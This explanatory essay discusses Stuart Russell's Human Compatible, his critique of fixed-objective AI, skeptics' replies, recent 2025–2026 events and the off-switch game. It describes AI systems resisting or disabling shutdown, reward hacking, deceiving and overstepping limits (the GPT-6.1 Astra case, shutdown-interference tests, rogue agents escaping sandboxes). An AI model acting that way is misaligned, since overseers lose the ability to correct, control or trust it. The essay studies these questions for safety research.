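# Stuart Russell's Human Compatible and its case against the standard model of AI

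## What is the "standard model" of AI, and why does Russell reject it?

*Human Compatible: Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* (2019), by Stuart Russell, a professor of computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, is about how people could keep control of machines more capable than themselves. Russell also co-wrote, with Peter Norvig, a textbook that more than 1,300 universities use. The first edition, in 1995, ended with a section called "What If We Do Succeed?", which reached no firm conclusion. By 2013 Russell had decided that this question was possibly the most important one facing humanity. In *Human Compatible*, he discusses what intelligence is, then the dangers of building it into machines, and finally proposes a different kind of AI. He wrote the book for general readers and hoped that it would also persuade specialists to rethink their assumptions.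 According to Rohin Shah's review in the Alignment Newsletter (2019), he also had in mind scholars in other fields, who could help work out how people's behavior reflects what they want. A British reissue in September 2023 added an afterword on the intervening four years, according to *Human Compatible has been Reissued in the UK in 2023* (2023), an announcement by CHAI, Russell's research center at Berkeley.

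### One pattern in many fields

Russell objects to how AI researchers define their task. Their definition starts from the agent, which in AI means anything that perceives and acts, such as a person, a robot, a corporation, or even a thermostat. An agent's designer has to decide which action should follow from what the agent perceives, and so needs some idea of what makes an action the right one.

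AI took its idea of rational action from philosophy and economics, a history Russell traces in *If We Succeed* (2022), an essay that restates the book's argument. Aristotle held that people deliberate about means and take the end as given. In the seventeenth century Antoine Arnauld accounted for uncertainty by weighting the value of each possible outcome by its probability and choosing the action with the highest average value. Daniel Bernoulli replaced money with utility, a measure of how much an outcome is worth to a person. In the twentieth century John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that anyone whose preferences obey a few rules of consistency (for example, whoever prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C) behaves as if maximizing expected utility. In symbols, a rational agent picks the action *a* that maximizes the sum over outcomes *s* of P(*s* | *a*) × U(*s*), where P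 is probability and U is utility.

When AI began in the 1940s and 1950s, its founders applied this notion to machines. A machine counts as intelligent to the extent that we can expect its actions to achieve its objectives. People supply those objectives, and the machine pursues them. Russell calls this the standard model. In a shorter essay, *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he points out that neighboring disciplines work the same way.

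| Field | What people specify | What the method looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Search and planning | A goal and a cost for each action | The cheapest sequence of actions that reaches the goal |
| Reinforcement learning | A reward for each step, and a discount that makes later rewards count for less | A policy (a rule for choosing actions) with the highest expected discounted total |
| Control theory | A cost, typically the deviation from some desired behavior | The control signals that minimize the cost |
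| Statistics | A loss, which measures error | The estimate with the lowest expected loss |
| Economics | Individual utility, group welfare or corporate profit | The choice or policy that maximizes it |

In reinforcement learning, the machine maximizes the expected value of *r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ and so on, where *r*ₜ is the reward at step *t* and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Anything people care about that isn't reflected in these rewards has no influence on what the machine learns to do.

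Russell grants that the model has worked. It underlies route-finding, chip verification, and the programs that beat the world champions at chess and Go. But he argues that these successes came in settings where the objective was easy to write down.

### From a wrong objective to a loss of control

Driving, unlike chess, doesn't come with a built-in objective. The fourth edition of Russell and Norvig's textbook, *Artificial Intelligence*, uses the example of a self-driving car. A car with a strict goal of safety would never leave the garage, because any trip carries some risk from other drivers. Someone has to decide how much risk a given amount of progress is worth, how much the car may annoy other drivers, how gently it should brake, and so on, with no obvious end to the list. Quanta Magazine (2020) summarized Russell's view that nobody can include every goal, exception and caveat in a reward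 function and weight them all correctly, or even know what the right ones are.

Russell calls this the King Midas problem. Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, and it did, including his food, his drink and his family. His wish was clear, but it left out nearly everything else he cared about. In stories about genies, the third wish likewise undoes the first two. The mathematician Norbert Wiener drew the same lesson for machines in 1960, after watching a checkers program learn to beat its creator. He wrote that if we cannot interfere effectively with a machine once it is running, we had better be sure that its purpose is "the purpose which we really desire". For most of the field's history, mistakes in the objective did little harm because researchers worked in laboratories and simulations, where they could reset the system, correct the objective and try again. They may not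 be able to do that with a machine operating in the world.

Russell then argues that a machine has no reason to question its objective. In an interview with the careers organization 80,000 Hours, published as *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*, he imagined people shouting at a machine that it was destroying the world. The machine would carry on, because their protest is not part of what it optimizes. He added that two common kinds of reinforcement learning produce agents with no internal representation of the objective. The reward shapes these agents during training, but afterwards they have no objective they could inspect and find mistaken.

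Russell uses this to argue that machines would try to preserve themselves even if they did not fear death. His best-known line is "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Suppose a robot scores 1 if the coffee arrives and 0 if it does not. It succeeds 95 percent of the time when left alone, but there is a 10 percent chance that somebody will switch it off first. Its expected score is 0.9 × 0.95, or 0.855. If it can disable the switch without lowering its score, its expected score rises to 0.95, so a robot that maximizes the score will disable the switch. Staying on is an instrumental subgoal, meaning that it is useful for almost any objective, as is acquiring money or computing power. The textbook gives the example of a chess machine able to act beyond the board, which might blackmail its opponent or bribe the audience to make noise while the opponent thinks. Both actions would follow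 logically from having victory as its sole objective.

The robot in this example must be able to discover that it can disable the switch and work out the consequences. A simple program cannot, which is why the argument concerns capable machines. For the same reason, Russell and Norvig hold that a wrong objective does more harm the more intelligent the system is. Suppose people care about *s*, which they told the machine to maximize, and also about *v*, which they forgot to mention. A more capable machine has more actions to choose from, so the best *s* it can reach will be at least as high as before. But nothing protects *v*, and the machine will give up a great deal of *v* wherever doing so gains it a little *s*. This is only a tendency, because extra capability would do no damage if *v* happened to rise along with *s*. Russell therefore has to assume that in an open world the objective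 nearly always leaves something out, and that there is nearly always some way to trade it for a higher score. In *If We Succeed*, he concludes that the standard model makes a future under machine control "almost inevitable".

A broader worry, which Russell calls the gorilla problem, underlies these steps. About seven million years ago, one primate line split into the branches that led to gorillas and humans. Gorillas now have essentially no control over their own future, because humans, who are more intelligent, decide what happens to them. People who build superintelligent AI, meaning AI that makes better decisions than people across nearly all tasks, risk putting themselves in the gorillas' place. Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that "we should have to expect the machines to take control". The comparison shows only that greater intelligence can bring power over others, and it is imperfect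 because gorillas did not design humans. Russell finds this difference hopeful, since losing control of AI would be a design failure whose cause designers can look for.

Russell traces the problem with the standard model to its definition of intelligence as achieving one's own objectives. That definition is reasonable for people, who are entitled to pursue their objectives, but machines have no such entitlement. He therefore proposes to judge machines by whether their actions can be expected to achieve *our* objectives. A machine can't be certain what those are, because they are in people and it can only gather evidence about them. In the 1980s AI researchers accepted that a machine could not know the state of the world for certain, but they still assumed that it knew its objective perfectly, even in problems like recommending a medical treatment, where patients, relatives, doctors and insurers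 may all want different things. Russell's three principles for a new kind of machine start from uncertainty about the objective. He keeps the standard model as a special case for tasks such as chess, where people can state the whole objective.

### Social-media feeds as the present-day example

Russell's main evidence that this already happens comes from the algorithms that choose what people see on social media. They typically maximize clicks or some related measure. An algorithm can get more clicks by learning what a person likes, or by changing the person to be more predictable. Someone with strong and settled opinions is easier to predict than someone with varied interests, so the algorithm can show them more of what they will click on. Russell concludes that such algorithms learn to manipulate their users, and that this "may be contributing to growing polarization and extremism".

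The mechanism depends on how far ahead the algorithm optimizes. If it only picks the item most likely to be clicked right now, changing anyone's tastes does not help it meet that goal. An algorithm that learns to maximize clicks over months might make some poor recommendations early on if they led the user to click more reliably later. Russell assumes this second kind and refers to the algorithms' "long-term objective".

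The blogger Scott Alexander objected to Russell's social media example in his otherwise admiring *Book Review: Human Compatible* (Slate Star Codex, 2020). He cited a study in which social media use did not increase support for right-wing populism, and in which use of online media in general was associated with slightly less support. He also cited studies in which YouTube's recommendations did not tend to radicalize viewers and may have done the reverse. He cautioned that the first finding was partly a correlation, which he distrusts on principle, and that some people had told him YouTube's earlier algorithms, which the studies did not cover, were much worse. His larger complaint was that Russell's presentation would alarm less careful readers, even though a careful reader would find that Russell knows most of the objections.

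These studies weaken the claim about extremism more than the claim about manipulation. A feed could make people more predictable by narrowing their interests to one hobby or one kind of joke, and surveys of political attitudes would not detect that. To test Russell's mechanism directly, researchers would have to randomly assign people to feeds with different objectives, keep them there long enough for their tastes to shift, and measure how predictable their choices had become. Neither the observational studies of populism nor Russell's own evidence provides such a test. The example is best read as a plausible illustration. The argument about far more capable machines does not depend on it, though Alexander is probably right that it makes the argument easier to accept.

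### Does the criticism fit language models?

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In the first, the model learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. The second stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare the model's answers, and a separate program learns to predict which answers they will prefer. The developers then adjust the language model so that its answers score well with that program.

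Both stages formally follow the standard model, since each has a numerical target that the developers chose, but in substance they fit it less closely. The first stage's target concerns only text, and a system that imitates human writing picks up much of what people take for granted, including that someone who asks for coffee does not want it at the expense of everything else. Midas's wish left out this kind of knowledge. The second stage even resembles Russell's own proposal, because it draws information about human preferences from human choices. But in his proposal the machine keeps learning what people want while it works, whereas RLHF gathers most of that information beforehand and condenses it into a score. This difference is not absolute, because users can still correct a model in conversation.

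Russell also argues that a reward signal, which is evidence about what people want, should be kept separate from the actual reward. RLHF tends to merge the two, so a model can learn to earn a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure. Researchers call this reward hacking, and it is a modern form of the Midas problem. Paul Christiano, whom Patel (2026) credits in *Paul Christiano* with inventing RLHF, still worries about it. According to Patel's summary of their interview, Christiano expects that fixing reward hacks and building better graders will help for the next few generations of models, and thinks that no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control.

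Shah raised a harder problem for the book in 2019. He agreed with Russell's change of definition, but thought the book gave the impression that safety comes down to having the machine optimize the right objective. If powerful AI comes out of a learning process, the right objective may not be enough. Training selects whatever internal workings score well on the training examples, and several different goals might score equally well. Suppose a robot learns to fetch coffee in buildings where the coffee machine always stands next to a red door. It may have learned to look for red doors. Nobody specified that goal, and nobody would notice it until the robot entered a building where the coffee machine stood somewhere else. Researchers use the term "inner alignment" for the task of making the learned goal match the intended one. Russell's alternative faces the same difficulty, since a developer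 who tries to train a machine to serve human preferences may get one that has learned something else.

Shah traced the disagreement to different expectations about how AI would develop. Russell thought AI still needed several conceptual breakthroughs, and in 2022 he expected the field to return within a decade to systems built from parts with a clear meaning. The decade is not over, but the language models that lead the field in 2026 are large trained networks of the kind Shah had in mind. Russell's own statements have moved in the same direction. In *If We Succeed* he wrote that the dangerous objectives would be ones people had put into the machines. A year later he told CNN (2023) that nobody knows whether language models have "their own internal goals that they've learned". In written testimony to a US Senate subcommittee that July, Russell (2023) called the models opaque because their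 internal principles of operation are unknown. If language models do have goals of their own, machines that faithfully pursue what people specified are only part of the danger.

The behavior of recent models supports both sides. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that most current language models were "pretty well aligned", although he remained very worried about future ones. Russell's argument, read strictly, implies that systems trained on such crude targets should have behaved worse. Then in September 2026 OpenAI canceled the October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra, which had failed tests of safety and alignment, including honesty (Stanciuc, *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*, 2026). According to Jackson's *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (2026),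 OpenAI's head of safety systems said that the model was more prone than earlier ones to deceive and to overstep its limits in pursuit of a task. This overstepping looks a lot like the behavior of the single-minded machine in *Human Compatible*. Either a badly chosen reward or a goal picked up in training could have produced it.

### Russell's remarks of October 2026

Russell said of OpenAI's decision, "I think it's about time," in The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible* (2026). InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* ("Fully aligning AI with human interests is impossible," 2026) gives a fuller account of the interview in Ukrainian. Russell said there that he had first used the term "alignment" for this problem in 2014 and now regretted it, because it had led people to think that the only solution was a perfectly aligned machine, one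 that knew exactly what humans wanted and helped them get it. He called that goal unattainable. He also objected to treating alignment as something developers do once, after which they can leave the system to run by itself.

Russell's position has hardly changed in substance, although the headline suggests a retreat. His 2019 argument already assumed that nobody can transfer human objectives perfectly to a machine, and the uncertain machine was his answer to that problem. His regret over the word is a real change. His own textbook defines the "value alignment problem" as getting the objectives put into the machine to agree with those of humans, which invites the reading he now rejects. In the same interview, Russell criticized a proposal by Anthropic's leadership to slow the pace of AI development. He asked instead for compulsory government certification of models before they reach the market,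 like that for passenger aircraft, which are not allowed to fly until they have passed long trials.

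## How does the book answer people who doubt the danger, and who has been right so far?

Russell answers the skeptics in a chapter called "The Not-So-Great AI Debate", which he adapted for the magazine IEEE Spectrum in October 2019 as *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*. He writes in the book that he has yet to see a reasonable objection to the view that badly designed superintelligent machines would be a serious risk. He thinks some objections are hardly worth answering and collects them under the heading "Instantly Regrettable Remarks". These include the arguments that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and haven't taken over the world, and that machines will never kill millions of people because they never have. He takes the remaining objections more seriously, and his replies to them vary in strength.

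### Impossible, meaningless or far away

In 2016, Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) reported that there was "no race of superhuman robots" on the horizon and that one was probably not even possible. Russell replied that the report gave no argument for this, and asked what evidence could show that no arrangement of atoms outperforms the human brain. He suspected tribalism, an instinct to defend the field against a perceived attack. His reply mostly shifts the burden of proof. The brain shows that matter can produce human-level intelligence, but not that engineers can build something better. He also read a lot into one sentence, since a person can doubt that there will ever be a race of robots without doubting that software could outthink people.

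In *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017), also known as "The Myth of a Superhuman AI", Wired's founding editor Kevin Kelly argued that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase because intelligence has many dimensions. Russell answers with chimpanzees, which probably have better short-term memory than people. By Kelly's reasoning, humans are therefore not smarter than chimpanzees, yet chimpanzees survive only because humans allow it. This refutes the objection as Kelly stated it. Kelly is still right that a machine can be far ahead of people in one respect and behind them in another, and nobody knows exactly which abilities it would need to take control.

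The AI researcher Andrew Ng said that worrying about superintelligence was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Russell replied that when to start depends on how long a solution takes as well as on when the problem arrives. If astronomers found an asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to act. If a danger is 50 years away and the solution takes 40, work that starts in 20 years will finish 10 years late. In a 2016 article, *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Allan Dafoe and Russell also warned about confident predictions. In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed extracting energy from atoms as "moonshine", and less than 24 hours later Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction.

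Russell is right that a distant date is no reason to wait. But astronomers would know the asteroid's path, whereas in 2019 nobody knew what kind of AI would become dangerous, and safety work aimed at the wrong kind might be of little use.

In *Can artificial superintelligence match its hype?*, Kanta Dihal (2020) regretted that the chapter doesn't also address whether superintelligence deserves so much attention when existing AI already causes harm. She thought war and global warming were much bigger risks to Russell's children. Russell's replies don't answer this objection, because someone can accept that the risk from superintelligence is real and still rank it below others.

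### Off switches, Luddites and the culture of safety

Perhaps the most common response among AI researchers, according to Russell, is that "we can always just switch it off". He answers that a superintelligent machine will have thought of this and taken steps to prevent it. He compares relying on the switch to trying to beat the Go program AlphaGo by "just putting stones on the right squares". The comparison works if the machine is better than people at the contest over whether it gets switched off, but the switch may still work against a less capable machine. Scott Alexander of Slate Star Codex made an argument that doesn't depend on superintelligence, about the related idea of keeping AI in a sealed box. He wrote that if nearly everyone uses AI for nearly everything, boxing it is no more plausible than boxing electricity. His argument also applies to switching AI off.

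Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, compared people who warn about AI to the weavers who threw their shoes into mechanical looms. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, said that arguing against AI meant arguing against safer cars and better diagnoses. Russell replied that Turing, Wiener and Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, had all raised concerns, and that nuclear safety engineers are not "against electricity". He added that there will be no benefits without safety. From 1991 to 2010 the world added about a tenth as much nuclear capacity per year as it had just before the Chernobyl accident. Russell's reply refutes the accusation, which was about the motives of people who warn about AI and did not address their argument. The nuclear example is less clear than he suggests, since some countries may have lost more by abandoning nuclear power than they would have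 by keeping it.

The psychologist Steven Pinker trusted the "culture of safety in advanced societies" to eliminate serious risks, and thought it wrong to sound the alarm. Russell replied that a culture of safety consists of people who point out possible failures and prevent them. This is a good answer to Pinker's complaint about the warnings, but it doesn't refute the milder prediction that engineers will solve the problems as they appear. Russell told Luisa Bomke (2026), in *It's time to get rid of the CEO*, that when the first edition of his textbook came out, he too expected researchers to find safeguards once the risks became apparent.

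The evidence since then is mixed. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after it failed safety tests. But Russell told Damian Whitworth in late 2025 that the head of one AI company, whom he didn't name, expected effective regulation only after a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, because no company could leave the race by itself (*We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks*).

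### Would an intelligent machine have good goals?

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who then directed AI research at Facebook, held that machines will have no instinct for self-preservation "unless we build these emotions into them". Pinker took a similar view. The introduction to his *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* quotes him attributing despots' lust for power to natural selection in one species of primate and denying that it is an inevitable feature of intelligence. Russell replied that even a machine without emotions has a reason to stay on, because staying on is an instrumental subgoal that helps it achieve its objective. His argument refuted the claim that only a built-in drive could make a machine protect itself. Whether real machines will do so depends on how single-mindedly they pursue objectives and how well they understand their situation.

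In 2025, researchers found that in tests, some language models interfered with attempts to shut them down. As far as anyone knows, no developer had set out to give these models a survival instinct, so the results count against the simplest form of LeCun's claim. But they don't confirm Russell's explanation. The models may have learned in training that finishing a task earns a reward, which would fit his argument. Or they may have imitated the many stories about machines resisting their makers, or failed to identify which instruction took priority. A defender of LeCun could say that training a model on such stories builds the instinct in. The claim could then still hold, but it would no longer be reassuring, because developers who can build in a drive without noticing can't promise to leave it out.

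LeCun has not changed his mind. In October 2026 he had "zero concerns" about human extinction, according to *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Emily Forlini, 2026). *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* (Ana Maria Constantin, 2026) reported that he blamed recent incidents with rogue AI agents on leaky sandboxes, the closed environments in which developers test agents. A leak explains how an agent could get out, but not why the agent used it.

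Other skeptics expect intelligence itself to bring good goals. Russell responds by citing David Hume, who argued in the eighteenth century that reason alone supplies no goals, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who developed this idea into the orthogonality thesis in *Superintelligence* (2014). The thesis holds that how intelligent an agent is places almost no limit, in principle, on what it ultimately wants. In the formula for expected utility, the probabilities P represent a machine's knowledge of the world and the utilities U represent its goals, so an engineer can replace U without changing P. Russell gives the example of a self-driving car, which doesn't start refusing to go to addresses divisible by 17 as it becomes a better driver.

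Russell says that Hume "refuted" the opposing view, which goes too far, because some philosophers in the tradition of Immanuel Kant still hold that a fully rational being would recognize moral duties. The thesis is also only about what is possible, so it can't be used to predict which goals a given kind of training will tend to produce. Nor does a language model have a separate U for an engineer to replace. Still, a remark by LeCun himself supports the thesis. At a press event in Seoul, he said that developers can fine-tune language models so that they don't give dangerous answers, according to Park Ji-eun (박지은, 2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* ("Yann LeCun: AI rule over humanity is science fiction"). If developers have to do that, the models' intelligence alone did not prevent dangerous answers.

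The roboticist Rodney Brooks thought that any program smart enough to subvert human society in pursuit of goals people had set would have to understand the problems it was causing them. Russell replied that the machine may understand these problems very well, but if its objective leaves them out, they are "none of its concern". Brooks's claim, read literally, is only that the machine would understand the harm, and Russell can accept that.

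In *We shouldn’t be scared by ‘Superintelligent AI’* (2019), a New York Times essay, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued that intelligence is a single integrated system. She wrote that a generally intelligent machine's objectives will develop along with its other qualities as it becomes part of human society, without anyone having to "insert" them, and that common sense, values and social judgment will temper how it pursues them. She admitted that she couldn't prove this. David Leslie, an ethics fellow at the Alan Turing Institute, reviewed the book for Nature in *Raging robots, hapless humans* (2019). He struggled to see any intelligence in Russell's imagined machine that suffocates humanity while removing acid from the oceans.

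If "intelligence" includes good judgment, Leslie is right by definition, but calling the machine something else wouldn't make it less dangerous. Mitchell's argument is better because she describes how machines might come to share human values. But it needs another step, because a machine could know what people value without pursuing it, just as a successful swindler understands what the victim cares about.

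Language models have partly confirmed what Mitchell expected, since they learned a good deal of common sense from human writing. This makes Russell's examples of absurdly literal machines much less convincing now. His argument doesn't depend on them, though, because he allows for a machine that understands the harm and does it anyway. GPT-6.1 Astra's tendency to deceive is hard to attribute to a lack of social understanding, because deceiving people requires some idea of what they will believe.

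### The skeptics' forecasts and Russell's own

The chapter ends with a joke by Alexander, who observed that skeptics and believers both opposed panic and bans on AI research, and both thought a couple of bright people should start working on the problem. The two sides have since moved apart. Whitworth reported that Russell signed a letter in October 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligent AI until people could do so safely.

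Mitchell wrote in 2019 that generally intelligent AI would take "many decades, if not centuries". In November 2026, AI systems helped produce a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old problem about prime numbers. According to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026), this was one of many results within ten days that month, some of which came from a 16-year-old running an AI system from her laptop. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* reports that models can also complete software tasks that would take a professional a full day. Given this progress, Ng's comparison with Mars no longer holds, and Mitchell's "many decades" looks very unlikely.

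The claim that superintelligence is impossible has also become harder to defend, though events have not refuted it, because no system is superintelligent yet. VentureBeat notes that human researchers still set the agenda, supply the first strategies and interpret the results. AI has also been unreliable in ordinary work. Russell's example is the payments company Klarna, which dismissed customer service staff in favor of AI and hired people back six months later. In Seoul, LeCun said that outside mathematics and software, AI mostly reproduces knowledge that people already have, and that it doesn't understand the physical world well enough. This unevenness fits Kelly's view of intelligence. But mathematics and software are large parts of AI research, so a machine that excels at them could help remove its own weaknesses.

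Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance that AI could fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat below half. Patel reported that Christiano gives a one-in-three chance that superintelligence able to overthrow the government could exist within a year if nobody slows down. Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning and a longtime Berkeley colleague of Russell's, remains unconvinced. In an interview with Arthur Cerf (2026), *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, he called superintelligence "a science-fiction term."

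Russell's own forecasts have a mixed record. In 2016 Etzioni asked AI researchers when superintelligence would arrive, and Russell, like 67.5 percent of those who replied, chose "more than 25 years", or after 2041. Etzioni took that answer as a sign that the respondents saw no threat, and Dafoe and Russell objected. In the book, Russell recalls telling a private meeting that superintelligence might come within his children's lifetime, a forecast too vague to test for a long time.

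Russell was more specific about what AI still lacked. Rohin Shah listed the breakthroughs Russell considered necessary: understanding language and common sense, building up knowledge cumulatively as human cultures do, discovering how to organize actions into larger ones, and deciding what to think about next. Shah replied that learning alone might be enough. He was right about language, which models came to handle through training on ever more text. The other items are harder to judge. Newer models work through a problem at length before answering, which is a way of managing thought, but people can reasonably disagree about whether this was a conceptual breakthrough or just more learning.

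Russell's recent predictions have done worse. In late 2025 he told Whitworth that language models "may have reached pretty much the plateau", because developers had used up all the high-quality text. He repeated the doubt in January 2026 in the interview with Bomke, which Handelsblatt (2026) printed in German. This time he also considered reasoning models, which he described as language models combined with a systematic search through possible steps, and he thought they would probably fall short too. He gave a 25 percent chance that the necessary new ideas would arrive before the investment bubble burst. In February he said, "I’ve never really bought into this scaling argument," according to *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of $3 trillion AI bubble* (2026). He complained that the industry was training circuits when programs, which can express more, would need much less data and energy.

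The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came nine months later, and Russell's claim of a plateau now looks mistaken. Many experts shared his doubts about short timelines in 2025 but in early 2026 began to predict an imminent intelligence explosion, according to 80,000 Hours. His forecast that the bubble would burst has no date and could still come true, though 80,000 Hours also reported that Anthropic's revenue was growing at an annualized rate of 8,400 percent, which weakens his reason for expecting it. It is unclear whether the advances of 2026 involved the new ideas he was waiting for, because he declined to tell Handelsblatt what they were.

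Russell underestimated the speed of AI, as did many of the people he criticized. The mistake weakens their argument more than his, because his case for early preparation never depended on a date. He told Handelsblatt that the 25 percent scenario was in a way the worse one, since the world would then have systems more powerful than people and no way to control them.

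## How would the three principles make a machine accept correction?

Russell proposes three principles as an alternative to the standard model. A machine's only objective should be to satisfy human preferences, which in the book include everything a person cares about, even how the whole future goes. The machine should start out uncertain about those preferences. It should ultimately learn about them from what people do.

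Under the first principle, a machine exists only to satisfy human preferences. It has no interests of its own, so staying switched on matters only insofar as it helps people. A household robot should learn that its owner wants coffee in the morning, but it shouldn't come to want coffee itself. Under the second, the machine is initially uncertain what those preferences are, which rules out the fixed objective of the standard model. Under the third, it learns them from human behavior, so designers don't install their own moral ideals, and no single instruction or reward settles what people want. Russell intends the principles as a guide for designers, not as rules coded into the machine like the laws that Isaac Asimov's fictional robots obeyed.

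### Learning what people want from what they do

The method behind the third principle came from an attempt to simulate insects. In 1997 Russell and two colleagues who studied how animals move wanted to train a simulated insect by reinforcement learning, but they didn't know what reward real flies and cockroaches were maximizing. While walking to the supermarket, Russell noticed that the slope and uneven paving changed his gait, and he realized that they already had the behavior and needed to infer the reward from it. He called this inverse reinforcement learning. His colleague Pieter Abbeel later used it to fly model helicopters through aerobatics. Copying a pilot's control movements works badly because conditions never repeat exactly. Abbeel's program instead inferred the path the pilot was aiming for and flew it better than the pilot did.

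The machine begins with a prior, the probabilities it gives to different possible preferences before it sees any evidence. It then updates them by Bayes' rule:

P(preference | behavior) ∝ P(behavior | preference) × P(preference)

Russell gives the example of a robot that is unsure whether a traveler prefers aisle seats. Suppose it starts with a 50 percent probability that she does, and expects 80 percent of people who prefer aisle seats to check the seat map, but only 20 percent of those who don't. If she accepts a window seat without checking the map, the probability that she prefers aisle seats falls to 20 percent. The result depends on the robot's model of how people act on their preferences.

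Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the person behaves as if the machine weren't there. But a surgeon with a robot student would explain what she was doing and point out mistakes to avoid, which would make no sense if she were operating alone. Russell and his colleagues therefore turned the problem into an assistance game between a person and a machine:

1. Both players receive the same payoff, which depends on the person's preferences.
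2. Only the person knows those preferences, and the machine starts with a prior over them.
3. The person acts, knowing that the machine is watching, and the machine updates its probabilities.
4. The machine chooses the action with the highest expected payoff, taking into account what it could still learn, and the game continues.

In the book's simplest example, Harriet makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. Robbie the robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose Harriet values a paperclip at 45 cents and a staple at 55 cents. If she were alone, she would make two staples, worth $1.10. But Robbie would take that as a request for 90 staples, for a total of $50.60. If she makes one of each, Robbie makes 50 of each, and the total is $51. She gives up ten cents of her own output to send a clearer message, and Robbie does as well as he would if he knew her exact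 values.

Uncertainty about the objective would not by itself change a machine's behavior. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* points out that a machine that can't learn more about the objective can average the possibilities and pursue the result, just as in the standard model. Russell's machine behaves differently because people keep giving it evidence about the objective while it runs.

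### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, including Russell, 2016) uses a small assistance game to study whether a machine would let people switch it off. The machine can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the person decides whether to allow it. Suppose the machine estimates that the action has a 0.7 probability of being worth +50 to the person and a 0.3 probability of being worth −50.

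| Machine's choice | Result if the action is good (0.7) | Result if the action is bad (0.3) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +50 | −50 | 20 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for a rational person | +50 | 0 | 35 |
| Wait for a person who errs at rate *e* | 50(1 − *e*) | −50*e* | 35 − 50*e* |

A rational person allows the action when it is good and presses the switch when it is bad. Waiting is therefore worth 15 more than acting, which is the expected loss she prevents (0.3 × 50). The machine has no reason to disable the switch, because she would press it only when that served the machine's objective.

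This machine waits because a press of the switch gives it information about the action, whereas the coffee robot described earlier treated being switched off as an accident. If this machine also expected to be shut down at random 10 percent of the time, waiting would be worth only 18, and acting at once would be better.

The theorem holds for any beliefs about the action's value *U*. With a rational person, waiting beats the better of the other two choices by

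Δ = E[max(*U*, 0)] − max(E[*U*], 0)

where E is the expected value. This can't be negative, because in every case the person picks the better of *U* and 0. It is positive whenever the machine gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad. Even a machine that is 99 percent sure of the +50 gains half a point by waiting.

The proof needs several assumptions. The person must know what the action is worth to her and choose accordingly. The machine must aim to maximize her payoff and assign some probability to the action being bad. Waiting must not reduce the payoff. The game ends after one decision, and the person's choice is the machine's only source of information about *U*.

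People make mistakes, however. In the example, the machine waits only if the person's chance of error, *e*, is below 0.3. This threshold equals the machine's own chance of being wrong about the action because the possible gain and loss are the same size. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) extended the calculation to any beliefs and any pattern of errors. If the person errs equally often whether the action is good or bad, and acting looks worthwhile on average, the machine waits only when *e* is below L/(L + G). L is the probability that the action is bad times the average loss, and G is the probability that it is good times the average gain. In the example, this gives 15/(15 + 35), or 0.3.

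A machine is sometimes right not to defer to a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't give the child an off switch. They also found that making the machine as uncertain as possible doesn't solve the problem. A machine that is more uncertain than the evidence warrants asks when it should act, which makes it less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from.

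### Wrong beliefs and finished learning

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, examined machines that start from the wrong beliefs. Suppose the action is worth −50, but the machine starts out certain that it is worth +50. The machine then has nothing to gain by waiting, and if there is any chance that the person will err, it acts at once. Even if it sees her reach for the switch, it can only conclude that she is making a mistake.

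In Carey's own example, a programming error reverses a sign in 10 percent of machines, which then count a large loss as a gain. Half of these machines ignore the instruction to shut down in a situation where the error leads to a loss of 50. The average loss across all machines is therefore 2.5, while the most anyone can gain from the game is 2. Carey found that hard-coding obedience to the shutdown instruction makes the game worthwhile again, unless the machine can avoid the situations in which the button works. He argued that because a shutdown button is for when everything else has failed, it should depend on something like one small, verified piece of code rather than on the whole prior being right.

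According to Rohin Shah, the book's answer is that a machine should never give any possibility zero probability. It could start with simple hypotheses about what people want and add more complex ones when the simple ones explain their behavior badly. Shah thought this could work in principle but might take too much computation. Carey considered exact reasoning over every possible set of values intractable. Giving every possibility some probability is also not enough if people make mistakes. If the machine in the example gives the bad outcome a probability of one in a thousand, it defers only to someone who errs less than once in a thousand decisions. More evidence could correct the prior, but it might arrive after the harm.

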